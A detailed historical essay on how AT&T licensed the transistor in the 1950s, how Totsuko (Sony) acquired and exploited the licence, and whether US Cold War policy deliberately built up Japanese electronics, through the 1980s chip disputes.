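# The licensing of the transistor to Sony as a precedent for sharing strategic technology with allies

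## Why AT&amp;T licensed the transistor, 1947–1956

In the early 1950s AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, licensed its transistor patents to outside companies for a standard fee. Totsuko, a small Tokyo firm that renamed itself Sony in 1958, was one of the companies that paid. The historian Chris Miller, in *Chip War* (2022), places Sony's rise within an American Cold War policy of building up Japanese electronics. On that reading, the licence is a precedent for sharing strategic technology with allies, including AI and advanced chips today. How good a precedent it is depends first on why AT&T licensed the transistor and what licensees got for the fee.

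### The transistor and its owner

A transistor is a small solid device that amplifies an electric current or switches it on and off. Vacuum tubes had done both jobs, but they were bulky and fragile, used a lot of power and often burned out. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, physicists at AT&T's research laboratory, Bell Labs, got the first transistor to work on 16 December 1947. According to Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor* (2022), Brattain wrapped gold foil around a plastic wedge, slit the foil at the tip to make two contacts, and pressed them onto a piece of germanium. Their supervisor, William Shockley, then developed the junction transistor, a sturdier version made of three semiconductor layers, which became the industry's standard design.

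AT&T owned nearly all the stock of Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, and the two companies jointly owned Bell Labs, according to Western Electric's handbook for its managers (1964). Bell Labs did the research and designed prototypes, Western Electric made the equipment in volume, and the regional Bell telephone companies put it into service. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) puts the group's revenue in 1950 at $5.3 billion, or 1.9% of US GDP, and its share of the country's long-distance telephone facilities at 98%.

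### What $25,000 bought

AT&T charged a non-refundable advance of $25,000 (about $245,000 in 2021 money) for a transistor patent licence, and credited the advance against later royalties. The royalty was 5% of the transistor's net selling price in 1950, and AT&T cut it to 2% in 1953. The advance covered the royalties on a licensee's first $500,000 of sales at the 5% rate, and on its first $1.25 million at 2%.

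Those were large sums for a new industry. Texas Instruments, one of the first licensees, took its first transistor order in December 1952, for ten devices at a total of $100. At that price, a company had to sell 50,000 transistors before it owed royalties beyond the $25,000 advance. Western Electric and a few other firms had made only about 90,000 in total by 1952, according to the website History of Computer Communications. For a small maker, the advance was in effect an entry fee. But AT&T waived royalties on transistors for hearing aids, to honor Alexander Graham Bell's work on those devices.

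Making a working transistor took more than a patent license. Manufacturers also had to know how to purify the germanium, grow the crystal and attach the leads, and patents left out much of this practical knowledge. Bell Labs shared what it knew at two meetings with rather different guest lists.

The first symposium ran from 17 to 21 September 1951 at Bell Laboratories' site in Murray Hill, New Jersey, and nearly 300 people came. Bell asked the armed services to nominate guests from their own ranks and their contractors. According to *1951 Transistor Symposium* (1951), in the company magazine Bell Telephone Record, the material was "restricted" and only US citizens and people whom the services had cleared could attend. The speakers covered the physics of the transistor and the circuits an engineer could build with it, but not how to make one. McMahon, who attended for Hughes Aircraft, recalled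 in *The Great Transistor Symposium of 1951* (1990) that Bell kept its processing secrets for companies that became patent licensees.

More than 100 of the licensees' people attended the Transistor Technology Symposium from 21 to 29 April 1952, which included a visit to Western Electric's transistor plant in Allentown, Pennsylvania (Computer History Museum, *1952*). Texas Instruments, which then made military electronics and had no semiconductor experience, shows how much a visitor could learn. Burgess's history of the company (2011) describes how its engineer Boyd Cornelison saw Bell's crystal puller, which draws a single crystal out of molten germanium, and sketched it from memory in a hotel room that night. The company grew its first crystal that June, from a seed crystal Bell had supplied, and was producing transistors by August. Late in the year it hired Gordon Teal, the Bell scientist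 who had championed single crystals.

Others got less out of it. A laboratory head from the radio company RCA complained that Bell had presented so much theory that the group became too tired to listen. An engineer at General Electric complained that Teal's published papers on crystal growing always left out the details needed to make the crystals grow, a clear example of the gap between a publication and know-how.

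AT&T's attendance list for the April meeting, which a journalist obtained from the company archive for EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75*, has 37 companies on it. Twelve were foreign, all of them European: six British, three West German, and one each from France, the Netherlands and Sweden. No Japanese company appears on that list or on a second AT&T list of the 35 firms that took out the original licences. The Computer History Museum places Sony at the meeting, but this is almost certainly a mistake, since Totsuko did not apply for a licence until 1953. However, Bell's official history, which EEJournal also quotes, counts 40 licensees in attendance, 14 of them foreign, so a few names remain unaccounted for.

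Bell compiled what it taught in April 1952 into two volumes, *Transistor Technology*, which engineers called "Ma Bell's Cookbook". (The Computer History Museum instead gives the nickname to a 1951 reference volume.) The two volumes were originally classified. Van Nostrand, a commercial publisher, released a later edition in 1958, and by then the public could buy a book containing much of what the first licensees had paid to learn.

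### Why AT&T shared

An antitrust suit gave AT&T a reason to be seen sharing the transistor at a low price. On 14 January 1949 the US government sued AT&T and Western Electric under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, as the federal judge Biunno recounted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981). The government mainly wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T, its parent. According to PBS's *Deciding to Share* (1999), Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, wanted to show while the case was still open that Bell shared its inventions willingly. The historians on whom Nagler and colleagues rely explain the low price the same way.

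Jack Morton, who led semiconductor development at Bell Labs, gave a reason for licensing that was unrelated to the courts. If the transistor was as important as Bell thought, the laboratory could not make all the technical contributions itself. "It was in our interest to spread it around," Morton said in a 1968 interview quoted in PBS's *Sharing the Technology* (1999). This makes commercial sense for AT&T, which made its money from telephone service and had hardly any competitors there. A licensee that did well in hearing aids or radios took no business from AT&T, while a cheaper or more reliable transistor from any manufacturer would improve the telephone network.

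It is hard to say how much each motive mattered. Morton's remark and the internal Bell memos that make the same point date from well after licensing had proved successful. But Bell was open about the transistor before the lawsuit, and had shown it to the press in June 1948, half a year before the government filed. The suit probably explains the terms (the same price for every applicant) better than it explains the decision to license at all.

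The armed services were divided over whether to keep the transistor secret. On 23 June 1948, a week before the press conference, Bell's research chief Ralph Bown demonstrated it to a group of officers and told them that reporters would soon see the same demonstration. He deliberately did not ask for permission, leaving the services to raise the matter if they wanted secrecy. Some officers did want it, but in the end nobody raised the matter, according to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999). The Korean War moved the military toward secrecy while the Justice Department was demanding openness, and Texas Instruments spent much of 1951 asking Western Electric for a licence without success.

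Yet the military was also the main customer for early transistors, and it stood to benefit from having several competing suppliers. Kelly opened the September 1951 meeting by saying that Bell had proposed it so that engineers could explore uses for the transistor, particularly in military projects.

According to Burgess, the military finally agreed that Bell could license anyone in a NATO country. That cannot be quite right, because AT&T's list for 1952 includes Ericsson, from neutral Sweden, and three firms from West Germany, which joined NATO only in 1955. Either the rule was looser than Burgess reports or someone made exceptions. In any case, the services consented, within limits, to something AT&T wanted to do for its own reasons. Washington may or may not have had a separate plan for Japan, but the decision to license did not start from one.

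### The 1956 settlement

The suit ended on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement the judge signed without a trial, testimony or findings of fact. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to confine itself to regulated communications and government work. It also had to license its existing patents, including the transistor's, free of royalties. *IBM, AT&T Agree to Release Patents; RCA Licensing Setup May Be Next*, a report in the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting, gives the number of patents as about 8,600. Applicants had to offer AT&T licences on their own relevant patents at a reasonable rate. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had a patent-sharing pact with AT&T, got free use only if they reciprocated. AT&T's president called the terms "severe", but most observers thought the company had won because it had kept its monopoly and Western Electric.

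The decree, which Western Electric reprinted in its handbook, treated know-how differently from patents. Under Section X, any applicant could license the patents. Section XIV also required AT&T to supply manufacturing drawings and specifications at a reasonable charge, but only to licensees "domiciled in the United States and not controlled by foreign interests", and any government department could restrict even that on grounds of national security. So after 1956 a foreign company could use the existing patents without paying royalties but had no right to the drawings.

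### What the licences did

Nagler and colleagues tried to measure how much invention the licences set off. Their yardstick is the patent citation: a new patent cites the earlier ones it builds on, so a count of later citations gives a rough idea of how much follow-on work an invention has prompted. They collected the patents of Bell's transistor researchers published up to 1952, dropped those that wartime secrecy orders had delayed, and found matches for 72 of the remaining 83. A match was a patent from outside the Bell System with the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1952. They then estimated

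citations = β₁ · Transistor + β₂ · Post + β₃ · (Transistor × Post) + error

where "Transistor" marks a Bell transistor patent and "Post" marks the years from 1953. The coefficient β₃ captures how many more citations the transistor patents gained after licensing than the control patents did. It came out at 2.02, against an average of 1.48 for the control patents in the same years. In other words, yearly citations by other companies rose by about 135% of the control average.

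Inventors with no connection to Bell accounted for essentially all of the increase, and young, small companies for about 30% of it. None of it came from telecommunications, where AT&T kept excluding competitors. Firms that had attended the symposia increased their citations by about six times the control average, but there were few of them, and roughly two-thirds of the extra citations came from firms that had attended neither. Nagler and colleagues conclude that the training helped, but that the patents and Bell's books were enough for many inventors. They acknowledge that the comparison somewhat overstates the training's effect, because the keenest firms were the most likely to attend.

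Citations did not rise again when the decree cut royalties to zero in 1956. Nagler and colleagues infer that access to the patents mattered more than the price. That seems plausible, but it is a fairly weak test because the royalty was already down to 2%.

The 135% figure calls for some caution because citations are only a proxy for follow-on invention. Patent examiners add some of them, and they miss improvements that a company keeps on its own factory floor. The transistor is also very hard to match. The most-cited patent in the control group was an RCA television patent, which was important but had a much narrower range of uses. Nagler and colleagues therefore ran a second test without matched patents, comparing citations to the same Bell patents from inside and outside telecommunications, and again found the jump outside. They say they cannot fully separate the effect of the licences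 from that of the training, because the two arrived together. They also cannot tell whether licensing produced inventions that would never have existed otherwise or only brought them forward by some years. Their main comparisons sort the citing inventors by size, market and ties to Bell, not by country, so the result is good evidence that outsiders gained from the licences but does not show how the gains were divided between American and foreign firms.

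## How Totsuko obtained the licence and learned to make transistors, 1952–1957

Masaru Ibuka, who had founded Totsuko with Akio Morita in 1946, visited the United States in March 1952 to see how Americans used tape recorders, then his company's main product. A friend there told him that Western Electric was licensing the transistor for $25,000. Ibuka had read about the original point-contact transistor and decided it had no future. But he had since hired a lot of young engineers and wanted to give them something difficult to work on, according to EEJournal. He could not get a meeting with Bell Labs or Western Electric, so before going home, he asked Shido Yamada, a friend in New York, to keep trying.

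Yamada called on Western Electric repeatedly. Tani's *The Formation of Japan's Semiconductor Industry and the Roles of Masaru Ibuka and Tadashi Sasaki* says that Western Electric was interested that Totsuko had developed a tape recorder on its own, and that it looked into Totsuko's technical record and finances. In the early summer of 1953, Western Electric invited Totsuko to send a representative. Morita signed a provisional agreement that August, and Western Electric showed him a transistor factory the next day.

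Totsuko therefore still had no licence when Bell taught its first licensees in April 1952. Kazuo Iwama, who ran Totsuko's semiconductor work, attended Bell's second symposium for licensees in January 1956, according to the Sony engineer Kawana in *The Development of the Silicon Transistor and Sony* (2014).

### Permission from MITI

Officials in Tokyo were harder to persuade than Western Electric. A Japanese company needed permission from the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) to spend foreign currency, and the $25,000 came to about 9 million yen. Okuyama recounts in *A History of Semiconductors* (2009) that MITI told Ibuka a small company could not easily make transistors and that it would not spend precious currency on the attempt. The ministry was content for the big electrical firms to work on transistors with American help.

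Ibuka's second application also failed, and when he told the ministry that Morita had already signed, officials were angry that the company had not asked first. EEJournal dates a shake-up of those officials to the end of 1953, while Okuyama says the responsible section chief moved in January 1954 and permission followed in February. The former Sony vice president Shikai, in *Sony's Transistor Development, Which Succeeded by Aiming at Radio* (2006), dates the formal licence to 1 January 1954. By all these accounts, the company waited roughly five or six months after Morita signed. Signing before approval was less defiant than it sounds, because Tani says the agreement would take effect only once MITI approved it.

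So the Japanese government held up the licence. No American official appears in any of these accounts, either helping Totsuko or obstructing it. Yet the NATO-only rule that Burgess reports would have excluded Japan, and the technical manuals that Morita brought home were originally classified. Someone on the American side had presumably relaxed both restrictions by August 1953, but none of these accounts records who did it or why.

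### What the licence left out

Totsuko's licence covered patents but not know-how, so Western Electric did not owe it equipment specifications or training. Morita did come back with *Transistor Technology*, the manual Bell had compiled for its licensees. Iwama picked a team of two physicists, a chemist, a mechanical engineer and an electrical engineer, who worked through the manual and Shockley's textbook together. But the manual had no photographs or drawings of the production machinery, according to Tani, and the team had to build that machinery.

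Iwama went to get the missing information in person, touring Bell Labs and Western Electric's plants, including the one at Allentown, from late January to April 1954. He could look at the machines and ask questions, but he could not take photographs or notes. He memorized what he saw, wrote it up with sketches in his hotel at night, and airmailed the pages to Tokyo. Texas Instruments' engineer had copied Bell's crystal puller in much the same way two years earlier. Iwama's reports came to 75 pages from this first trip and 256 in all, including those from four later visits, according to Shikai.

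Back in Tokyo, Totsuko and local manufacturers used the reports to build furnaces, purifying equipment and crystal cutters. When Iwama landed in April, his team met him with a working transistor of their own. (Shikai and Okuyama say it was a junction transistor, EEJournal a point-contact one.)

Totsuko bought some of what it needed from abroad. Ken Kiuchi, who joined in April 1954 and grew the company's crystals, lists the imports in *Development of Germanium Grown-Type High-Frequency Transistors for Radio* (2009): germanium oxide, pure graphite, a Westinghouse heating unit and a Leeds & Northrup temperature controller. A refined bar of germanium cost more than gold, so Kiuchi picked up stray crumbs with a licked fingertip.

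All this cost far more than the licence. Ibuka recalled that after six months of making prototypes, the company had spent about 100 million yen, twice its share capital and roughly eleven times the advance to Western Electric. He borrowed from banks on the basis of tape-recorder sales, without mentioning radios.

### Reaching radio frequencies

Western Electric's staff advised both founders against making radios. They told Morita to make hearing aids, and when Ibuka said at Allentown that he wanted to build radios, an engineer told him to do anything but that. The advice was reasonable. In a junction transistor, current has to cross a thin middle layer called the base, and a thicker base takes longer to cross. Above a certain frequency, the signal changes faster than the transistor can respond. The transistors of 1953 could amplify signals at sound frequencies, which was all a hearing aid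 needed, but AM stations broadcast at roughly 500,000 to 1,600,000 cycles a second.

Totsuko could make the three layers in two ways. For an alloy transistor, workers put a dot of indium on each side of a thin slice of germanium and heated it until the indium sank in. The germanium left between the dots was the base, and it was hard to make thin enough. For a grown transistor, they formed the layers while pulling a single crystal out of molten germanium. Kiuchi started with 65 grams of germanium containing a trace of antimony, which made it n-type (having spare electrons). When the crystal was about 30 mm across, he dropped in gallium, which made the next layer p-type (short of electrons). A few seconds later he added much more antimony, which made the rest n-type again. The p-type layer was the base, ideally 15 to 25 thousandths of a millimetre thick. One crystal could yield hundreds of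 transistors.

According to Shikai, Iwama at first rejected the grown type and changed his mind when the alloy transistors proved too slow. Hackaday's *How Sony Mastered The Transistor* instead says that Totsuko worked on alloy transistors first because Western Electric would not share its crystal-growing technology, but the evidence for this is thin. Bell had shown licensees its crystal puller in 1952 and had supplied Texas Instruments with a seed crystal. Okuyama says that Western Electric itself had not yet mastered the grown process. Western Electric gave Totsuko no drawings or instructions, but that was true of every process under a patent-only licence, and Sony's own engineers do not say in their accounts that it withheld crystal growing in particular.

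In the early grown transistors, the last layer contained about 160 times as much impurity as the base. Near the hot rim of the crystal, antimony from that layer spread back into the base and destroyed it, so only 35% to 45% of each crystal was usable. The best transistors had a cut-off frequency of about 3 megahertz. They only just worked in an AM radio, because gain starts to fall at frequencies well below the cut-off. Kiuchi says the number of transistors near 3 megahertz determined how many radios the company made.

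Tetsuo Tsukamoto, Kiuchi's supervisor, proposed replacing the antimony with phosphorus. RCA had already tried phosphorus and dropped it, and published measurements suggested that it would spread almost as fast as antimony. Tsukamoto's team tried it anyway and found that it spread much more slowly than that. The base now survived to the edge of the crystal, and the cut-off frequency rose to between 15 and 20 megahertz. Totsuko got this result by testing a published figure that others had trusted, and could not have got it from the licence or Iwama's notes.

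Okuyama says that Totsuko finished developing the phosphorus process in February 1955, in time for its first radio. Kiuchi and Shikai, who were both there, give a later date. Kiuchi remembers that the first radio used the antimony transistors, and Shikai dates the phosphorus work to around 1956. Their account is more likely, and it would mean that Totsuko sold its first radio with the poor antimony transistors.

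### The Esaki diode

The phosphorus transistors soon developed a new fault. The fine gold wire often short-circuited to the neighbouring layer when workers welded it to the base, and production stopped. Colleagues asked Tsukamoto whether he meant to ruin the company. The firm asked Leo Esaki, a physicist it had hired from its rival Kobe Kogyo in 1956, to find out how much phosphorus was too much.

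Esaki's group made junctions with very heavy doping on both sides. A student trainee, Takashi Suzuki, noticed that in one of them the current fell as the voltage rose, the reverse of normal behaviour. Esaki recognised that quantum tunnelling was the cause. The barrier at the junction was so thin that electrons were passing through it without the energy to climb over. The weld had been creating the same kind of junction by accident. The factory fixed the fault by measuring out the phosphorus more exactly, and Esaki used the effect to make a new component, the tunnel or Esaki diode.

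Japanese physicists received the result coolly in the autumn of 1957. Shockley praised it at a conference in Brussels the next year, and Esaki shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1973. He had left Sony for IBM long before, after Ibuka showed no interest in his plans for computer components. American industry gained both the discovery and the physicist from a company that had licensed the transistor only a few years earlier. Bell later learned from Sony more directly. Kawana relates that around 1961 Tsukamoto showed Bell Labs a silicon transistor that Sony had developed by following up work Bell had published. According to a story told at Sony, the surprised Americans asked to keep the samples.

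### The first radios

Totsuko had a working prototype radio in April 1954 and a model that looked finished in July, though Ibuka later said nobody could have sold it. That October the first transistor radio for American consumers, the Regency TR-1, went on sale at $49.95. An Indiana company made it under its Regency brand, using four transistors from Texas Instruments, and sold more than 100,000. Ibuka was crushed, and blamed MITI for releasing the currency so late. He was only partly right, because Totsuko's radio reached the shops at least ten months after Regency's and would probably have come second even if MITI had approved the agreement on the day Morita signed it. The ministry's first refusal, in 1952, may have delayed Totsuko more.

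Texas Instruments lost money at the Regency's price and stopped supplying transistors for it. Okuyama thinks Totsuko did better because it had planned the whole radio from the start, whereas Texas Instruments was looking for a way to sell transistors. Ibuka could accept early losses on the components. He ordered radio production when only about 5% of the transistors worked, over the objections of Iwama's team, reasoning that a 50% yield would cut the cost of each to a tenth.

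The first transistor radio model, the TR-52, never went on sale. Totsuko had a prototype by January 1955 but cancelled the model because the plastic case warped in the heat. The Computer History Museum says Sony sold the TR-52 in America from March 1955 for $29.95, but this is probably a mistake, since Shikai, who joined the radio design team that April, describes the cancellation in detail. Morita had taken samples to the United States in February, which may explain the museum's date.

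Its replacement, the TR-55, was the first Japanese transistor radio to go on sale. Totsuko announced it on 20 August 1955 at 18,900 yen, nearly two months' starting pay for a graduate. Okuyama says it went on sale that month, while Shikai says the end of September. Makers of portable valve radios called it a toy because of its poor sensitivity. The TR-63 followed in March 1957 (April, according to Shimura in *The First Product which was Presented to His Majesty the Emperor*). It was smaller than the Regency and sold in America for $39.95. Sony advertised it as "pocketable", and Ibuka later admitted to Shimura that the company had given its salesmen shirts with slightly larger pockets.

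### Japan without Totsuko's licence

Japan would have had transistors even without the licence. Government researchers at the Electrical Communications Laboratories got a point-contact transistor to amplify in 1950, before AT&T held its first symposium, and then began growing their own germanium crystals, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Discrete Semiconductor Devices, etc*. In *The Development of Semiconductor Technology in Japan and Its Background* (2009), Aoki criticises histories that begin with the transistor's arrival, because Japan already had many solid-state physicists who had collaborated before and during the war.

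The large companies had their own American sources of technology. Hitachi and Toshiba signed technology agreements with RCA in 1952, a year before Morita went to New York, and took out Western Electric patent licences in 1954. According to EEJournal, Mitsubishi was also working under RCA. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Release in Japan of the first commercial germanium transistors* (2019), Kobe Kogyo was selling transistors made by General Electric's alloy method by January 1954 and announced a transistor radio that month, but never brought the radio to market. By July 1956 five Japanese firms held Western Electric licences, if the hobbyist blog *Japanese Transistor History* is correct.

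These companies were in no hurry. Their valve business was booming, and Shikai says they studied the transistor as something that might one day replace valves. Totsuko had no valve business to protect, and it showed them a product that people would queue to buy. In 1956, the year after the TR-55, the big manufacturers were developing their own transistor radios. Hitachi, Toshiba and NEC all built dedicated transistor factories in 1958, and in 1959 Japan made about 86 million transistors, more than any other country.

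Ibuka believed that the Japanese electronics industry would have looked very different without Sony. He was not a neutral judge, but he may have been right about the timing. Without Totsuko's licence, the larger firms would probably have reached the mass market a year or more later. If no American company had licensed any Japanese firm, the industry would have lost much more, because Totsuko's rivals also depended on American patents and, through RCA, on American know-how.

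## Whether Washington meant to build up Japanese electronics, and what followed, 1945–1991

In November 1962 the Japanese prime minister, Hayato Ikeda, gave President Charles de Gaulle of France a Sony transistor radio. De Gaulle reportedly grumbled afterwards that Ikeda had behaved like a transistor salesman. Miller used the phrase as a chapter title in the part of *Chip War* called "The circuitry of the American world".

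Miller calls transistor radios Sony's first major success and says Texas Instruments had the technology earlier but "bungled the pricing and marketing". He argues more broadly that Sony's success was the kind of result Washington wanted. American officials supported Japan's return as a technological power because a prosperous Japan that depended on American technology and customers would stay on the American side. In the Analyse Asia interview *The Rise of Asia from the Semiconductors' POV with Chris Miller*, he adds that Japanese technological advances worried the United States only in specific instances and for a short time.

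This argument claims that Washington wanted a prosperous Japan tied to American technology and markets, and that it used Totsuko's licence to bring that about. The first claim could be true without the second. Ikeda's gift, made eight years after Totsuko got the licence, shows what the Japanese government was proud of, but it is not evidence for either claim.

### What the National Security Council wanted

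Good evidence supports the first claim. In 1948 the president's National Security Council (NSC) recommended rebuilding Japan's economy to strengthen an anti-communist ally, according to *Gimcracks, Dollar Blouses, and Transistors*, a history of American reactions to Japanese goods. Four years later, officials considered three futures for Japan, which Johnson (1952) summarised for the acting secretary of state in *Briefing Memorandum on NSC 125/1*. They thought a weak Japan that relied on American protection was impractical, and a rearmed Japan outside the alliance was dangerous because it might come to terms with its communist neighbours. That left a strong Japan allied with the United States.

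President Truman approved the resulting policy, NSC 125/2, on 7 August 1952, and Lay (1952) sent the text, *United States Objectives and Courses of Action With Respect to Japan*, to the departments that had to carry it out. The council's economic aims followed from its strategic ones. Japan needed imported raw materials and export markets, and might look to China if it could not find them in the non-communist world. American officials were therefore to make it easier for Japanese goods to enter the United States, encourage business ties between the two countries, and encourage the "modernization of Japan's industries" so that they could export more. Japan was to keep its embargo on strategic goods to China and North Korea.

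Robertson, in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, recalls that in April 1953 the council sent back a draft of its next policy paper because it had too little on whether Japan's economy could survive in the long run. President Eisenhower approved the final version, NSC 125/6, on 26 June. It appears in Gleason (1953), in a note also titled *United States Objectives and Courses of Action With Respect to Japan*. Officials were to avoid new duties or restrictions on Japanese exports, and to encourage private American investment in "technical assistance arrangements" with Japan. Morita signed with Western Electric less than two months later. This is the closest the council's policy comes to the licence, since a patent licence from an American company at least resembled the private arrangements the council wanted to encourage.

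But neither paper mentions electronics, transistors or Totsuko. Nor does Staats (1954), in *Progress Report on NSC 125/2 and NSC 125/6*, which covers the period up to September 1954, when Totsuko had already had its licence for months. It refers to private technical assistance in general terms, along with $40 million in World Bank loans and about $785 million of special American spending in Japan during 1953. Where Washington did choose particular industries to build up, it chose ammunition and explosives, with some military aircraft to follow. (The State Department's published edition leaves out a detailed annex, which may name others.)

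The next full policy paper, NSC 5516, reached the council in April 1955, too late to explain the licence. Robertson (1955), in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, told the secretary of state that the paper's basic thesis was to avoid pressing Japan to rearm at the expense of political and economic stability. The Defense Department still wanted Japan to spend more on its forces than the State Department thought wise. Robertson drew attention to Japan's long-run economic problem but named no industry.

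### Looking for an official hand in the licence

There is much less evidence for the second claim. Ibuka heard about the licences in March 1952, five months before Truman approved NSC 125/2, and AT&T was already selling them for its own reasons. The NSC papers and the Japanese and American accounts of the licence mention no American official who asked for it, reviewed it or approved an export to Totsuko. They also don't indicate that Americans pressed MITI to release the money, which Washington would have had good reason to do if it had picked Totsuko to carry out its policy.

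Still, papers written for the president would be unlikely to mention a small maker of tape recorders. Any record of who relaxed the military's restrictions for Japan is more likely to be in the files of the armed services or Western Electric than in those of the NSC. Such a record would be strong evidence for the second claim if it gave Japan's economic recovery as the reason.

Miller's wider argument doesn't depend on such a record, because a government can build up an ally by leaving its technology and markets open, without choosing a company or signing anything. Aaron Forsberg reaches a similar conclusion in his history of the period. According to UNC Press' *How America's Cold War policies helped foster Japan's dramatic postwar economic resurgence*, he used American, British and Japanese archives to argue that Cold War strategy and America's commitment to liberal trade were central to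 Japan's recovery. On this view, Washington's contribution was to let AT&T license the transistor to a company in a country the United States had recently occupied, let Iwama tour the factories, and then let Japanese radios into the American market.

This is the best argument for Miller's view, and it is fairly persuasive. But a government that had never thought about transistors would also have let all this happen. A better test is a case in which Japanese competition hurt an American industry and the industry asked Washington to stop it.

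### The 1959 petition

In 1959, American transistor makers objected to Japanese imports on national security grounds. Japan's transistor exports to the United States had risen from 1,000 in 1958, worth $7,000, to 1.8 million in 1959, worth $1.1 million, so the average price fell from $7 to about 60 cents. These figures come from a paper quoted in *A Very Old Semiconductors and National Security Trade Dispute*, a blog post that also reprints part of the industry's case.

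On 17 September 1959 the Electronics Industry Association petitioned the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization under a law that allowed limits on imports that threatened national security. The association argued that Japanese competition would slow the growth of American producers until they could no longer meet military needs. It also argued that workers would lose their jobs, that the country would lose their skills, and that there would be less research to keep American military electronics ahead of the Soviet Union's. The office opened an investigation on 2 October.

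The petition also covered transistors inside finished products. By one commonly cited count, Japanese companies sold about six million transistor radios in the United States in 1959, worth some $62 million. At five or six transistors each, those radios contained at least 30 million transistors, many times the number Japan shipped separately.

The government rejected the petition after about two and a half years, almost certainly in 1962. The paper quoted in the blog post dates the decision to 1963, but its footnote cites a magazine report of 8 June 1962 headed "Washington Rejects Transistor Import Quota". Counting two and a half years from the autumn of 1959 also gives 1962.

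An important American industry asked for protection in the name of national security at the height of the Cold War, and the government refused. This supports the open-market version of Miller's argument. However, the government rejected the petition on "narrow national security grounds", which suggests that officials asked whether the imports endangered military supply. It is unclear whether they also considered how a quota would affect Japan. The military question may have been easy to answer, because the armed forces bought specialised transistors from American companies and had little use for the cheap ones in pocket radios.

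Washington was also less generous over other goods. Under American pressure, Japan had agreed in 1957 to limit its cotton textile exports. *Gimcracks, Dollar Blouses, and Transistors* points out that American manufacturers and merchants did not consistently go along with the official policy of helping Japan. The government could have reversed its openness to Japanese electronics, but in 1962 it decided not to.

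### What American companies paid to enter Japan

Japan's own market was much less open. Carl Benedikt Frey's *How America Outcompeted Japan* (2025) describes how MITI made foreign companies license their patents to Japanese competitors before they could do business in Japan. Shigeru Sahashi, a senior MITI official, threatened to block IBM's operations there unless it licensed its patents to local firms at a royalty of no more than 5%, and IBM agreed.

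MITI put similar pressure on Texas Instruments, which wanted a factory of its own in Japan. Morita helped it get in. In 1968 Sony became half-owner of the plant, which made the project acceptable to the ministry. As part of the settlement, Texas Instruments licensed its patents to Japanese chipmakers. Sony sold its half to Texas Instruments a few years later. Both companies had started out in transistors with a Western Electric licence, and by this time Sony could help an American company in return.

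Totsuko had bought its licence from a willing seller, but IBM and Texas Instruments licensed their patents because MITI would otherwise have kept them out. American goodwill therefore explains only part of what Japanese companies learned from American ones. In NSC 125/2 the council had also hoped to encourage a "free, competitive economy" in Japan that followed fair trade practices, but it did not get one in electronics. Washington tolerated the imbalance for years, perhaps because it valued the alliance more than its companies' access to Japan.

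### Memory chips and the 1986 agreement

The competition that American producers had warned about in 1959 became serious in the late 1970s in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. In the Analyse Asia interview, Miller explains why DRAM suited Japanese companies. One maker's chips were much like another's, and everyone knew roughly what the next generation would look like. A company won by making that generation a few months before its rivals, cheaply and with few defects. Japanese firms paid more attention to manufacturing quality than most American firms did. They could also borrow at lower interest rates, often from banks with close ties to them, which let them keep building factories.

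Most American companies left the DRAM business, including Intel, which had started out in it. By 1989, according to Frey, Japan met about half of the world's demand for chips.

In 1986 the American and Japanese governments signed a semiconductor agreement. Japan promised to stop its companies selling chips below cost and to help foreign companies sell more in Japan. The following year the Reagan administration decided that Japan was not keeping to the agreement and put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. Miller thinks the policy failed, because limits on Japanese exports drove up DRAM prices and mainly benefited Korean companies. At about that time, American chipmakers were also passing technology to Samsung and other firms in South Korea, another American ally. They had mostly given up on making DRAM themselves and wanted a second source of supply to keep Japanese prices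 down.

The United States cited national security when it restricted the chip trade in the late 1980s, as the economist Kenneth Flamm (2024) notes in a review of *Chip War*. Miller therefore goes too far when he calls the dispute with Japan "a purely trade question", in contrast to today's conflict with China, in a later interview (Institute of Geoeconomics, *Semiconductors & the Economy of the Future with Chris Miller*, 2023). American planners were counting on better electronics to offset the Soviet Union's larger numbers of weapons, and Japanese companies had just overtaken American ones at making memory chips. Washington worried that the United States would depend on a friendly country for parts its weapons needed, but nobody there expected to fight Japan. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war* points out that Japan was a treaty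 ally without China's present military ambitions, and that America's rival was the Soviet Union.

### Toshiba Machine

An ally could also pass technology on to an enemy. Japan belonged to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist states. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, broke those controls by selling the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape ship propellers very precisely. The company falsely described the machines in its export application. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controllers. When the sale became public in 1987, American officials said it had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, though Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

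Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress passed sanctions against the companies. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine and toughened its export law. The milling machines had nothing to do with the transistor licence, but the case exposed a weakness in the bargain of 1952, which gave Japan access to American markets in return for keeping strategic goods from communist countries. The Japanese government had kept the export rules in law, but a Japanese company evaded them.

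It is less clear how much such leaks helped the Soviet Union. Flamm says that Miller is inconsistent about export controls, because he thinks accounts exaggerate their effect on the Soviet Union but later calls them potentially devastating against China. Declassified CIA estimates suggest a middle position, that the Soviet Union got enough foreign chipmaking equipment to meet its military needs, but at a very high cost, and that its civilian industry suffered most.

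### Why America pulled ahead again

Many Americans expected Japan's lead to last. *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage* (Langlois and Steinmueller 1999) mentions a 1993 book on this theme, most of whose predictions had already proved wrong when it came out. American chipmakers regained the largest share of the world market that year.

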